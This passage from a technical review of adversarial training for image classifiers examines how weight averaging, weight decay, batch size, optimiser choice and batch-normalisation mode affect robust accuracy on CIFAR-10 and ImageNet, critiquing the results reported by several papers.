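The baseline was also weak. Five years earlier, Pang and colleagues had reached 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack and 82.52% clean accuracy with a ResNet-18, both about 12 points higher. Two choices by Wang and colleagues probably explain much of the difference. They trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Pang and colleagues had found that Adam reduced AutoAttack accuracy by 4.5 points compared with stochastic gradient descent. Wang and colleagues also took their convolutional networks from a library of ImageNet models and changed only the last layer. The early layers of such networks shrink the image sharply, which suits large photographs better than 32-pixel ones.

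In the same rows of the table, the baseline's accuracy is 32.23% under 100-step PGD and 36.23% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack should give the lower accuracy if both attacks have the same perturbation limit, so the scores may not be comparable with those of other papers.

Wang and colleagues report final checkpoints, which is a further problem because replacing 20 adversarial epochs with ordinary ones leaves less time for robust overfitting. Comparing early-stopped networks would be more informative. When they varied the length of the first phase, 10 to 30 ordinary epochs left robust accuracy within 0.3 points of the baseline, and 50 epochs reduced it by 3.3 points. They also tried making the attack gradually more difficult during training, which often improved clean accuracy but did not consistently improve robustness. This agrees with the 2020 result on perturbation warm-up.

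### Weight averaging

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's weights, $\theta'$, for use at test time. The copy has no influence on training. After each update, the program moves this copy slightly towards the current weights $\theta$:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

The decay $\tau$ is a number just below 1.

With decay $\tau$, the weights from $k$ updates ago make up a share $(1-\tau)\tau^k$ of the average. The effective window is $1/(1-\tau)$ updates, which is 2,000 for a decay of 0.9995. On CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128, an epoch has 391 updates, so the window covers about 5 epochs. Weights from those 5 epochs make up 63% of the average, and weights from the last 15 epochs make up 95%.

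The window also depends on the batch size. With batches of 1,024 images, a decay of 0.9995 averages over about 41 epochs of CIFAR-10 instead of 5. Two papers can therefore report the same decay but average over very different lengths of training. To avoid this, Gowal and colleagues set the decay per 1,024 images and converted it to the batch size in use. Their best networks used 0.995 per 1,024 images, a window of about 205,000 images, or 4 epochs of CIFAR-10.

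They had first tested decays from 0.95 to 0.999 on a WRN-28-10 in batches of 128, with checkpoint selection in every run.

| Decay | Window (updates) | Accuracy under the combined attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging | – | 50.80 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 50.46 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 51.37 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 52.10 |
| 0.9975 | 400 | 52.31 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 52.21 |

Gowal and colleagues report that weight averaging with a decay of 0.999 gained 1.41 points. The score without averaging is a mean over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.23, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Switching from PGD training to TRADES gained 1.11 points in the same study, so averaging, which adds almost no overhead, helped as much as changing the training objective.

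A longer weight-averaging window is not always better. With extra images and batches of 1,024, a decay of 0.995 gained 0.73 points, but a decay of 0.999 lost 1.25 points.

Averaging acts partly like a learning-rate drop because both reduce the random movement of the weights. Each update uses a small batch, so its gradient is noisy and the weights jitter around a low point of the loss instead of settling there. Consider a single weight $\theta$ in a bowl-shaped loss with curvature $h$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the gradient noise. When $\eta h$ is small, the variance of the weight settles at about

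$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta) \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2h}.$$

A tenfold cut in the learning rate therefore cuts the variance tenfold. Averaging over a window of $N$ updates gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta') \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{1+N\eta h}.$$

With $N = 2{,}000$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $h = 0.045$, the denominator is 10, so averaging reduces the jitter as much as a tenfold drop in the learning rate. In flatter directions, where $h$ is smaller, averaging reduces it less.

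Weight averaging only partly resembles a learning-rate drop, because a drop also changes the course of training and averaging does not. At the lower rate, the network starts to fit finer details of the training images, including some that don't generalize to new images.

The learning curves of Gowal and colleagues are consistent with this account. The averaged network reached about 50% accuracy under forty-step PGD early in training and stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point matters less.

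Weight averaging did not prevent robust overfitting in experiments by Stutz and colleagues. With averaging, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.0% at the early-stopped checkpoint to 40.0% at the end of training. Averaging over a few epochs cannot undo a decline that lasts dozens of epochs, because by the end all the weights being averaged come from overfitted models.

### Sharp minima or memorised labels

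One explanation of robust overfitting is that the late epochs move the network from a flat region of the training loss into a sharp one. The loss on test images differs a little from the loss on training images, so the best weights for one are slightly wrong for the other. This mismatch raises the test loss much more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one.

Testing this requires a measure of flatness, and the obvious one fails. Stutz and colleagues computed the largest curvature of the loss for their baseline and got 1,990. When they rescaled the weights, it changed to 505 or 7,936, although the network was exactly as robust as before. They instead measured how much the loss under attack rises when random changes $\nu$ disturb the weights:

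$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta+\nu,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right] - \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

The perturbation to each layer can be up to half the length of that layer's weight vector, so it scales with the weights. The attack starts from scratch for each perturbed network. A low value indicates a flat minimum.

During training, this value rose as robust overfitting set in, so early stopping selected flatter weights. Across all their networks, its correlation with the loss under attack on test images was 0.85. The correlation was 0.54 when they searched for the most damaging weight change instead of drawing changes at random. The table gives some of their results, with accuracy under AutoAttack.

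| Training | Final test accuracy (%) | Early-stopped test accuracy (%) | Final accuracy on training images (%) | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 37.2 | 45.4 | 89.3 | 1.21 |
| Weight averaging | 40.0 | 47.0 | 90.0 | 1.28 |
| Label smoothing | 38.8 | 46.0 | 92.0 | 0.65 |
| Entropy-SGD | 41.4 | 43.1 | 53.9 | 0.28 |
| Label noise | 43.8 | 44.5 | 70.0 | 0.33 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 45.7 | 46.4 | 56.9 | 0.35 |

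Experiments that deliberately make the minimum flatter are more informative than a correlation about whether flatness causes robustness. Wu and colleagues proposed one such method, adversarial weight perturbation, in 2020. At each update, the method perturbs the images to raise the loss, then looks for a small change to the weights that raises it further. It computes the gradient at the changed weights and applies it to the original ones. In a sharp minimum, small weight changes raise the loss a lot, so training moves away from such minima. Gowal and colleagues cite a robust accuracy of 56.17% for the method without extra images, which was among the best results of its time.

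In the table, adversarial weight perturbation adds 8.5 points to final accuracy and almost removes the late decline. It adds only 1.0 point to early-stopped accuracy, so most of its benefit here comes from preventing overfitting. Stutz and colleagues found that robust overfitting returned when the weight perturbation was too small.

Some of the other results fit the sharpness explanation less well. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions, has the flattest minimum in the table but the lowest early-stopped accuracy. Weight averaging produces final weights that are more robust than the baseline's but no flatter, although researchers often credit it with finding flatter minima.

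The other explanation is that the network memorises its training labels. A hard label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, even for an image that the attack has made ambiguous. Late in training, at a low learning rate, the network can fit such labels only by learning peculiarities of individual images, which makes it confident for reasons that do not apply to new images. Memorisation would produce the gap between 89.3% robust accuracy on training images and 37.2% on test images. It would also produce the high loss under attack on test images, which reached about 4. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.3, so the overfitted network was often confidently wrong.

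If hard labels are the cause, softer or less reliable labels should help. Stutz and colleagues tried label smoothing, which softens the labels, and label noise, which replaces some labels at random. Both lowered the loss on test images late in training, but label noise raised final accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for label smoothing. The two methods give the network the same targets on average, so the hardness of the labels cannot be the whole explanation. Stutz and colleagues suggest that the randomness itself may matter, perhaps because a network gains nothing from memorising a label that keeps changing.

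These experiments cannot fully separate the two explanations, because the methods that almost removed the late decline changed both the flatness of the minimum and how closely the network fit its training images. Label noise and adversarial weight perturbation gave flatter minima, but they also lowered accuracy on training images from about 90% to between 57% and 70%. Adding unlabelled images, which makes memorisation harder, removed the decline completely and also flattened the minimum. Separating the explanations would require flattening the minimum while the network still fits its training images as closely as the baseline does. Label smoothing comes nearest to that in the table. It halved the rise in loss while accuracy on training images stayed above 90%, but the late decline was still 7.2 points, which suggests that a flatter minimum is not enough to prevent the decline.

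## Weight decay, batch size and optimiser

Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero, has long been used to keep networks from memorising their training images. In adversarial training, a fivefold change in its coefficient can change accuracy under AutoAttack by almost 6 points. The strength of this pull also depends on the learning rate, momentum, batch size and type of optimiser.

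### What the coefficient means

In its original, "coupled" form, weight decay adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. The gradient of this penalty is $\lambda\theta$, so a step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with learning rate $\eta$ becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta(\nabla L + \lambda\theta) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\nabla L.$$

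Weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at every update, before the usual gradient step. Most training code also uses momentum $\mu$, usually 0.9, which adds a fading sum of earlier steps to the current one. That sum includes the decay term, so the shrinkage per update grows to $\eta\lambda/(1-\mu)$, which is ten times as much when $\mu = 0.9$.

Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the decay term as well, and weights with large gradients hardly decay. AdamW is a variant that keeps the decay out of this division, which is why people call it "decoupled":

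$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of its square, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

One way to compare weight decay coefficients across optimisers is to calculate how many updates a weight would take to shrink to about 37% of its value if it received no gradient. This takes $(1-\mu)/(\eta\lambda)$ updates for SGD with momentum and $1/(\eta\lambda)$ for AdamW. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, a momentum $\mu$ of 0.9 and a coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.0005, SGD takes 2,000 updates, or about 5 epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a coefficient of 0.05 takes 20,000 updates, so its decay is ten times weaker even though its coefficient is a hundred times larger.

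### From 0.0001 to 0.0005 on CIFAR-10

Pang and colleagues ran PGD training with the three coefficients that earlier papers had used most.

| Network | Weight decay | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under ten-step PGD (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
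| WRN-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.21 | 49.74 | 47.58 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 86.73 | 51.39 | 49.03 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 86.97 | 57.57 | 53.26 |

"Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training" warns in its abstract that a slightly different weight decay can reduce robust accuracy by more than 7%. That figure is for ten-step PGD, where the difference on the WRN-34-10 is 7.15 points. Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, the difference is 5.76 points, which is about a fifth smaller but still far larger than the variation between random seeds.

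Clean accuracy on the WRN-34-10 varied by less than 0.3 points. When Pang and colleagues trained the same network without attacks, weight decay again made little difference to its final accuracy. Someone who tunes weight decay on clean images, or copies a value from ordinary training, will therefore miss its effect on robustness.

### Later overfitting, wider margins and smaller weights

In these experiments, networks with a small weight decay coefficient learned faster at first but began to overfit earlier. Earlier overfitting cannot fully explain their lower robust accuracy if early stopping works, because every score in the table comes from the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD. Pang and colleagues also tested this by moving the learning-rate drops for the two smaller coefficients from epochs 100 and 105 to epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting began. Clean accuracy then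 matched that of the network trained at 0.0005, but robust accuracy was still lower.

The early drop also shortened training at the full learning rate from 100 epochs to 40, which weakens the test. Gowal and colleagues gained 2.6 points by training for 100 epochs instead of 50, so some of the remaining difference may come from the shorter run. Trying several drop times for every coefficient and comparing the best results would be a fairer test.

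Pang and colleagues also plotted the decision boundary around individual images, with the PGD perturbation along one axis and a random direction along the other. The region of correct predictions was larger with a weight decay of 0.0005 than with 0.0001. They take this as evidence that weight decay widens the margin between images and the boundary. But this largely restates the result, since higher robust accuracy more or less means that the boundary is further away in the direction of the attack.

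Increasing weight decay helped less in shorter training runs, which gives the overfitting explanation some support. Raising the weight decay coefficient from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.47 points of accuracy under AutoAttack with 110 epochs of PGD training, but only 1.07 points with 15 epochs of one-step training. It added 1.42 points with 24 epochs of "free" adversarial training, which uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. The shorter runs had less time to overfit, but they also used different attacks and learning-rate schedules.

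Batch normalisation suggests another mechanism, which Pang and colleagues did not test. If batch normalisation follows a layer, doubling the layer's weights leaves its output unchanged, so shrinking the weights does not by itself make the network simpler. It does make training more mobile. The gradient of such a layer is inversely proportional to the length of its weight vector, so an update changes the weights by a relative amount of roughly

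$$\frac{\eta\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert}{\lVert\theta\rVert} \;\propto\; \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}.$$

Stronger weight decay keeps $\lVert\theta\rVert$ small, which keeps this relative step large, much as a higher learning rate would. In these layers, the long-run behaviour depends mainly on the product $\eta\lambda$, so changing either factor has partly the same effect as changing the other.

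### Larger coefficients

Rice and colleagues had already varied weight decay on a ResNet-18, to test whether it could replace early stopping. They tried 0.0005, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 5. Their smallest value is the largest in the table above, so they could not have seen the steep rise below 0.0005.

Their preprint gives two different best values, 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in a figure caption, both with a final robust error of 55.2% under ten-step PGD. An appendix table gives a final error of 51.4%, but the same row lists a rise of 8.8 points from the best checkpoint's 46.4%, which implies 55.2%.

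The caption's weight decay coefficient of 0.005 is more plausible than 0.05. With a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, a coefficient of 0.05 would decay the weights towards zero in about 20 updates. Rice and colleagues report that networks with large coefficients did not overfit, because they could barely fit the training images. But the winning network seems to have overfit, since both versions of its final error imply that it lost at least 5 points after its best checkpoint.

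With early stopping, raising the weight decay coefficient above 0.0005 gained very little on this network. The best checkpoint in the sweep had a robust error of 46.4%, compared with 46.7% for early stopping at the usual setting. Pang and colleagues' results, however, were several points worse with values below 0.0005.

### Adaptive weight decay

A fixed weight decay coefficient has to suit the whole training run. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2023), Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani described this difficulty as a conflict between the classification loss and the weight penalty. The classification loss dominates when the coefficient is small, so the network overfits, while a large coefficient lets the penalty dominate and prevents the network from fitting its training images. They ran a grid search on a WRN-28-10 trained with seven-step PGD and a cosine schedule, and found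 that the best fixed value was 0.00089, though even that run showed signs of robust overfitting.

Their method keeps the length of the decay term at a constant fraction $\rho$ of the length of the loss gradient, which means recomputing the coefficient at every update:

$$\lambda_t = \rho\,\frac{\lVert\nabla L(\theta_t)\rVert}{\lVert\theta_t\rVert}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.022, the gradient has length 0.5 and the weight vector has length 10, the coefficient is 0.0011. Halving the gradient's length to 0.25 halves the coefficient, while shrinking the weights raises it. The program smooths the coefficient slightly over successive updates and treats it as a constant when computing gradients, so it adds negligible computation.

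On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 45.19% with the best fixed weight decay coefficient to 50.03% with the adaptive one. Clean accuracy rose from 84.31% to 87.08%, and the length of the weight vector fell from 35.6 to 7.1. Robust accuracy also improved on the other five datasets, by 0.5 to 6.9 points. Ghiasi and colleagues tried up to twice as many values for the fixed coefficient as for the adaptive one, so unequal tuning effort is unlikely to explain the gain.

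A weak baseline may explain part of the gain from adaptive weight decay. On the same architecture and under comparable attacks, Gowal and colleagues' plain PGD training scored 47.49% with a cosine schedule and 50.80% with a piecewise one. Adaptive weight decay may therefore be recovering much of the accuracy lost with the cosine schedule. Ghiasi and colleagues also set aside a tenth of the training images for validation, which lowers the scores of both their baseline and their adaptive method. Running the adaptive method with a piecewise schedule would show how much of the gain remains.

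Their CIFAR-100 experiments show that weight decay and the optimiser interact closely. Each run trained a WRN-28-10, either for 200 epochs with SGD or for 100 epochs with ASAM, an optimiser that favours flat minima much as adversarial weight perturbation does.

| Optimiser | Weight decay | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.0005, the best fixed value for SGD | 60.15 | 22.53 |
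| ASAM | 0.0005 | 58.09 | 22.55 |
| ASAM | 0.00281, after a new search | 62.24 | 26.38 |
| SGD | Adaptive, $\rho$ = 0.022 | 61.39 | 27.15 |
| ASAM | Adaptive, $\rho$ = 0.022 | 63.93 | 29.54 |

A team that switched to ASAM and kept the old weight decay coefficient would have concluded that the optimiser does not improve robustness. Searching again for the best fixed coefficient added 3.8 points. Adaptive weight decay added another 3.2 without a new search, since Ghiasi and colleagues kept the value of $\rho$ they had used with SGD. Avoiding that search is probably the method's main advantage, because most people who change optimisers do not repeat the search for weight decay.

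### Why ImageNet behaves differently

The CIFAR-10 result does not hold for every kind of adversarial training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) started with two networks already trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. These were a vision transformer (ViT-S), which processes an image as a set of patches, and a modern convolutional network (ConvNeXt-T), both with a few extra convolutional layers at the input. They then trained both networks adversarially for 50 epochs, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and heavy data augmentation.

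| Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Weight decay 0.005 | Weight decay 0.05 | Weight decay 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 44.0 | 44.0 | 37.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 47.2 | 47.5 | 27.5 |

Singh and colleagues say that varying the weight decay coefficient around their default of 0.05 has no impact on robustness, but their results support this only for smaller values. Reducing the coefficient tenfold made almost no difference, while raising it tenfold lowered robustness by 6.8 points on the transformer and 20 points on the convolutional network. The default was therefore already good enough, though robustness still depends on avoiding values that are far too large.

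The default comes from the recipe for ordinary ConvNeXt training, which uses AdamW, so these coefficients are on a different scale from the CIFAR-10 ones. For example, 50 epochs of ImageNet in batches of 1,024 take about 62,500 updates. With AdamW at an average learning rate of 0.0005, a weight that received no gradient during those updates would keep 86% of its pre-trained value with a coefficient of 0.005, 21% with 0.05 and practically none with 0.5.

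The difference at the low end probably comes from overfitting. PGD training on CIFAR-10 usually starts from random weights and goes through 50,000 images 100 times or more. Singh and colleagues used over a million images, altered them heavily and showed each one 50 times, which makes memorisation much harder. A small coefficient should therefore do the most harm in long runs on small datasets with light augmentation. No experiment described here varies these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear whether the data, the pre-training or the architecture matters most.

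### Batch size and the learning rate

Pang and colleagues also varied the batch size while keeping training at 110 epochs. A larger batch means fewer updates per epoch. The linear scaling rule compensates by raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, so a batch of 512 gets a rate of 0.4 instead of 0.1. The table gives accuracy under ten-step PGD, the only attack they used for this comparison.

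| Batch size | WRN-34-10, rate 0.1 (%) | WRN-34-10, scaled rate (%) | ResNet-18, rate 0.1 (%) | ResNet-18, scaled rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 54.69 | 54.86 | 51.31 | 52.48 |
| 128 | 56.60 | 56.60 | 53.58 | 53.58 |
| 256 | 52.90 | 56.09 | 52.20 | 52.52 |
| 512 | 50.17 | 55.49 | 50.69 | 53.36 |

On the WRN-34-10, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 at a fixed learning rate lowered robust accuracy by 6.4 points, and scaling the rate recovered 5.3 of them. Clean accuracy again did not reflect the drop, as it was 86.07% with the smaller batch and 86.29% with the larger one at the unscaled rate.

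Much of this drop in accuracy may come from weaker weight decay. Weight decay is applied at every update, and a batch of 512 gives a quarter as many updates per epoch as a batch of 128. With a coefficient of 0.0005, it therefore has about the same decay per epoch as a batch of 128 with 0.000125. Its accuracy of 50.17% is close to the 49.45% that Pang and colleagues measured at 0.0001. A batch of 256 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.00025, and its accuracy of 52.90% is close to the 52.08% they measured at 0.0002.

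If this explanation is right, raising the weight decay coefficient to 0.002 at a batch size of 512 should help about as much as raising the learning rate, but Pang and colleagues do not report such a run. The explanation also does not account for the WRN-34-10 at a batch size of 64, where scaling the learning rate changed almost nothing, or the ResNet-18 at 256, where scaling added only 0.3 points.

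Both networks did best with a batch size of 128, but earlier researchers had chosen the other settings for that size. These results are therefore better evidence for adjusting the learning rate along with the batch size than for using 128 in particular.

### Was Adam given a fair trial?

Which version of SGD is used hardly matters. Pang and colleagues compared ordinary momentum with Nesterov momentum and with two forms of gradient centralisation, which subtracts the mean from each gradient. Accuracy under AutoAttack differed by at most 0.3 points among the four on the ResNet-18 and by at most 0.6 on the WRN-34-10.

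Adam and AdamW did much worse than SGD with momentum. On the WRN-34-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.19% with SGD, 46.52% with Adam and 45.79% with AdamW. On the ResNet-18, it was 48.51%, 44.04% and 42.39%, respectively.

The comparison tested both Adam variants only at a learning rate of 0.0001, and the paper describes no search for a better one. AdamW's weight decay is an even bigger problem. The paper mentions no coefficient for AdamW other than its default, 0.0005. At that setting, decay alone would have shrunk a weight by only 0.2% over the run's 43,000 or so updates. AdamW's 45.79% is close to the 46.43% that SGD reached with a coefficient of 0.0001, so too little decay could account for most of AdamW's deficit.

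Adam's result is harder to explain because its coupled decay depends on the size of each weight's gradients. Pang and colleagues claim only that the Adam variants do worse with a piecewise schedule. The results show that replacing SGD with Adam in an SGD recipe is a bad idea. Ranking the optimisers would require searching over both learning rate and weight decay for each one.

### Learning rate and black-box attacks

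The attacks so far, apart from Square Attack, use the network's own gradients. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights but can use a transfer attack or a query attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on substitute networks and hopes that they also fool the target. A query attack involves sending altered images to the target and learning from its outputs.

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, found that the learning rate affects robustness to transfer attacks and query attacks in opposite directions. However, they tuned networks with ordinary training and included adversarial training only as a rival defence. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD and tested them at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The transfer attack used ten substitute networks, and the query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries per image.

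| Learning rate | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under transfer attack (%) | Accuracy under query attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 |

They explain this by the smoothness of the loss. A high learning rate leads to flatter minima, and they argue that flatness with respect to the weights goes with smoothness with respect to the image. On a smooth network, a query attack has to change the image more before the prediction flips. But the substitute networks are smooth too, so their gradients point in similar directions and their adversarial examples transfer easily. A low learning rate reverses both effects. Reducing weight decay also improved resistance to transfer attacks.

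The gain against transfer attacks may depend on the attacker not adapting. All ten substitutes used the default hyperparameters, including a learning rate of 0.1, so a target trained at 0.0001 differed from them in an unusual way. An attacker who suspected this could also train substitutes at a low rate. The gain also came with a 12-point loss in clean accuracy.

Adversarial training protected much better against both attacks than hyperparameter tuning did. A search over 100 combinations of hyperparameters found a single ordinary network with 87% clean accuracy, 51% accuracy under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. The adversarially trained network had 86%, 69% and 68%. Zimmer and Karame correctly say that tuning needs less compute. They did not vary the learning rate within adversarial training, so their result gives no reason to expect the same conflict between transfer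 and query attacks in PGD-trained networks.

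## Batch-normalisation mode and other details of the attack code

Two teams can use the same learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs and still train different networks, because the code that computes the attack involves choices that papers often leave out. The best-measured of these choices concerns batch normalisation. For each feature channel, a batch-normalisation layer subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $b$:

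$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + b.$$

In train mode, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch. In eval mode, which testing also uses, they come from running averages. Every forward pass in train mode updates these averages. For the running mean $r$, the update is

$$r \leftarrow (1-m)\,r + m\,\mu_{\text{batch}},$$

where the update rate $m$ is often 0.1. Passes in eval mode leave the averages unchanged.

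In PGD training, each update runs the attack passes first and then a final pass that trains the weights. The final pass uses train mode, but the attack passes can use either train or eval mode. Mądry et al. and Rice et al. used train mode for the attack passes, while the TRADES code uses eval mode. The choice affects which network the attack targets and which images contribute to the running averages.

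### Ten attack passes and one training pass

Suppose the attack takes ten steps and the update rate is 0.1. In train mode, all eleven passes update the running mean. The final adversarial batch contributes 10% of it. The pass before that contributes 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on, so the ten attack passes together contribute

$$0.9\,(1-0.9^{10}) \approx 59\%.$$

The remaining 31% comes from earlier weight updates. In eval mode, only the final adversarial batch updates the running mean. It again contributes 10%, and the final adversarial batches of earlier weight updates contribute the other 90%.

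Pang and colleagues prefer eval mode because, in train mode, the running averages mix finished adversarial images with half-finished ones, which could blur the statistics the network uses at test time.

Train mode also makes the running averages noisier. About 69% of the running mean comes from a single batch of images, so it is only about as stable as a plain average over two batches, compared with 19 in eval mode.

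### The effect on clean and robust accuracy

Pang and colleagues ran PGD training in both modes on six architectures.

| Network | Clean accuracy, train mode (%) | Clean accuracy, eval mode (%) | AutoAttack accuracy, train mode (%) | AutoAttack accuracy, eval mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52 | 83.48 | 48.51 | 48.75 |
| SENet-18 | 82.20 | 84.11 | 48.72 | 48.95 |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.38 | 86.33 | 51.58 | 51.24 |
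| GoogleNet | 83.97 | 85.26 | 48.73 | 48.83 |
| DPN26 | 83.67 | 84.56 | 48.50 | 48.30 |
| WRN-34-10 | 86.07 | 87.38 | 52.19 | 51.93 |

Eval mode raised clean accuracy on every network, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose on three networks and fell on three. These changes were at most 0.34 points, about as much as results can differ between two random seeds.

On Wide ResNets, eval mode may slightly reduce robustness. Pang and colleagues compared the modes in six pairs of PGD-trained WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20 networks, with various activation functions and amounts of label smoothing. Eval mode gave lower accuracy under AutoAttack in all six pairs, by 0.1 to 0.8 points.

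With TRADES, eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.6 to 1.4 points in eight pairs, while the change in accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from −0.6 to +1.1 points. The largest gain was partly luck, because that run scored 54.64% and the same configuration averaged 54.28% over five seeds.

The mode therefore affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy mainly by changing clean accuracy, which can distort comparisons between methods that use different modes. At a weight decay of 0.0005 and a limit of 8/255, TRADES in eval mode has 85.48% clean accuracy, only 0.6 points lower than the 86.07% of PGD training in train mode. When both methods use the same mode, TRADES is 1.9 to 2.0 points lower.

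Using train mode by mistake during testing is a different problem, because it changes what the score measures. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) report in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* that the vulnerability they attribute to batch normalisation disappears when test-batch statistics replace the recorded ones. But each prediction then depends on the other images in the batch, so the score no longer describes a classifier that handles images one at a time.

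### Separate statistics for clean and adversarial images

Some methods train on clean and adversarial images together, so the implementer must decide whether the two kinds should share batch statistics. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) recommended putting both kinds in every batch. Xie and Yuille found in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) that mixing them this way could ruin robustness. They trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and tested it with 2,000 steps of PGD aimed at a random wrong class.

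| Training images | Normalisation | Accuracy under attack (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | Batch | 39.2 | 62.3 |
| Clean and adversarial | Batch, shared | 20.9 | – |
| Clean and adversarial | Batch, separate | 38.3 | 64.4 |
| Clean and adversarial | Group | 39.0 | 67.5 |

In the third row, clean and adversarial images pass through separate batch-normalisation layers but share all other weights. The scores were measured using the adversarial layers. With the clean layers, the same network had 79.3% clean accuracy. The user has to choose one set of layers for all test images, because nobody knows which images an attacker has altered. Group normalisation computes its statistics within each image, so mixing clean and adversarial images in a batch does not affect them.

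Xie and Yuille's explanation is that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, and that one set of batch-normalisation statistics fits neither. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) had given the same reason for using separate layers, although its aim was higher clean accuracy.

Separate batch-normalisation layers also have separate scales and offsets, and later experiments suggest that these matter more than separate statistics. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022, *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with shared statistics but separate scales and offsets. It was as robust as a network with fully separate layers. When the scales and offsets were shared too, robustness fell almost to zero, even with group normalisation. They attribute the conflict with Xie and Yuille's result to their own stronger attack, which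 succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class.

*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated the two factors on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Statistics | Scale and offset | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under ten-step PGD (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.06 | 49.75 | 7.03 |
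| Separate | Shared | 85.49 | 49.39 | 42.96 |
| Shared | Separate | 81.86 | 50.99 | 44.63 |
| Separate | Separate | 82.77 | 51.33 | 46.19 |

Either kind of separation recovers most of the robustness at this limit. At 16/255, separate scales and offsets gave 23.43% under AutoAttack, while separate statistics gave only 10.64%. The first row of the table also shows that weak tests can mislead. The fully shared network scores within two points of the best one under ten-step PGD but has hardly any robustness under AutoAttack.

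Plain PGD training avoids this problem because it uses only adversarial images. TRADES uses both clean and adversarial images, but its penalty for differences between the two sets of predictions probably prevents the problem. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues added a similar penalty to the fully shared network at 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.48% to 23.60%.

Their results also weaken the argument about blurred running averages. When they recomputed the adversarial layers' statistics on clean images in the network with separate layers, accuracy under AutoAttack went from 46.19% to 46.55%. If statistics from entirely clean images don't reduce accuracy, statistics from a mixture of finished and half-finished adversarial images probably have little effect. Half-finished images are also closer to clean ones, so including them should raise clean accuracy, yet clean accuracy is lower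 in train mode. Running statistics can still matter in other settings. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), which separates lightly and heavily augmented images, reports noteworthy gains from very small differences in these statistics.

A slightly weaker training attack may also explain the higher clean accuracy in eval mode. The attack is computed using running averages, but the weight update uses batch statistics, so the perturbations do not quite fit the network being updated. Xie and Yuille found that the running and batch variances still differed on some channels of their adversarially trained network. Using batch statistics during the attack without adding them to the running averages would test this explanation, but Pang and colleagues report no such run.

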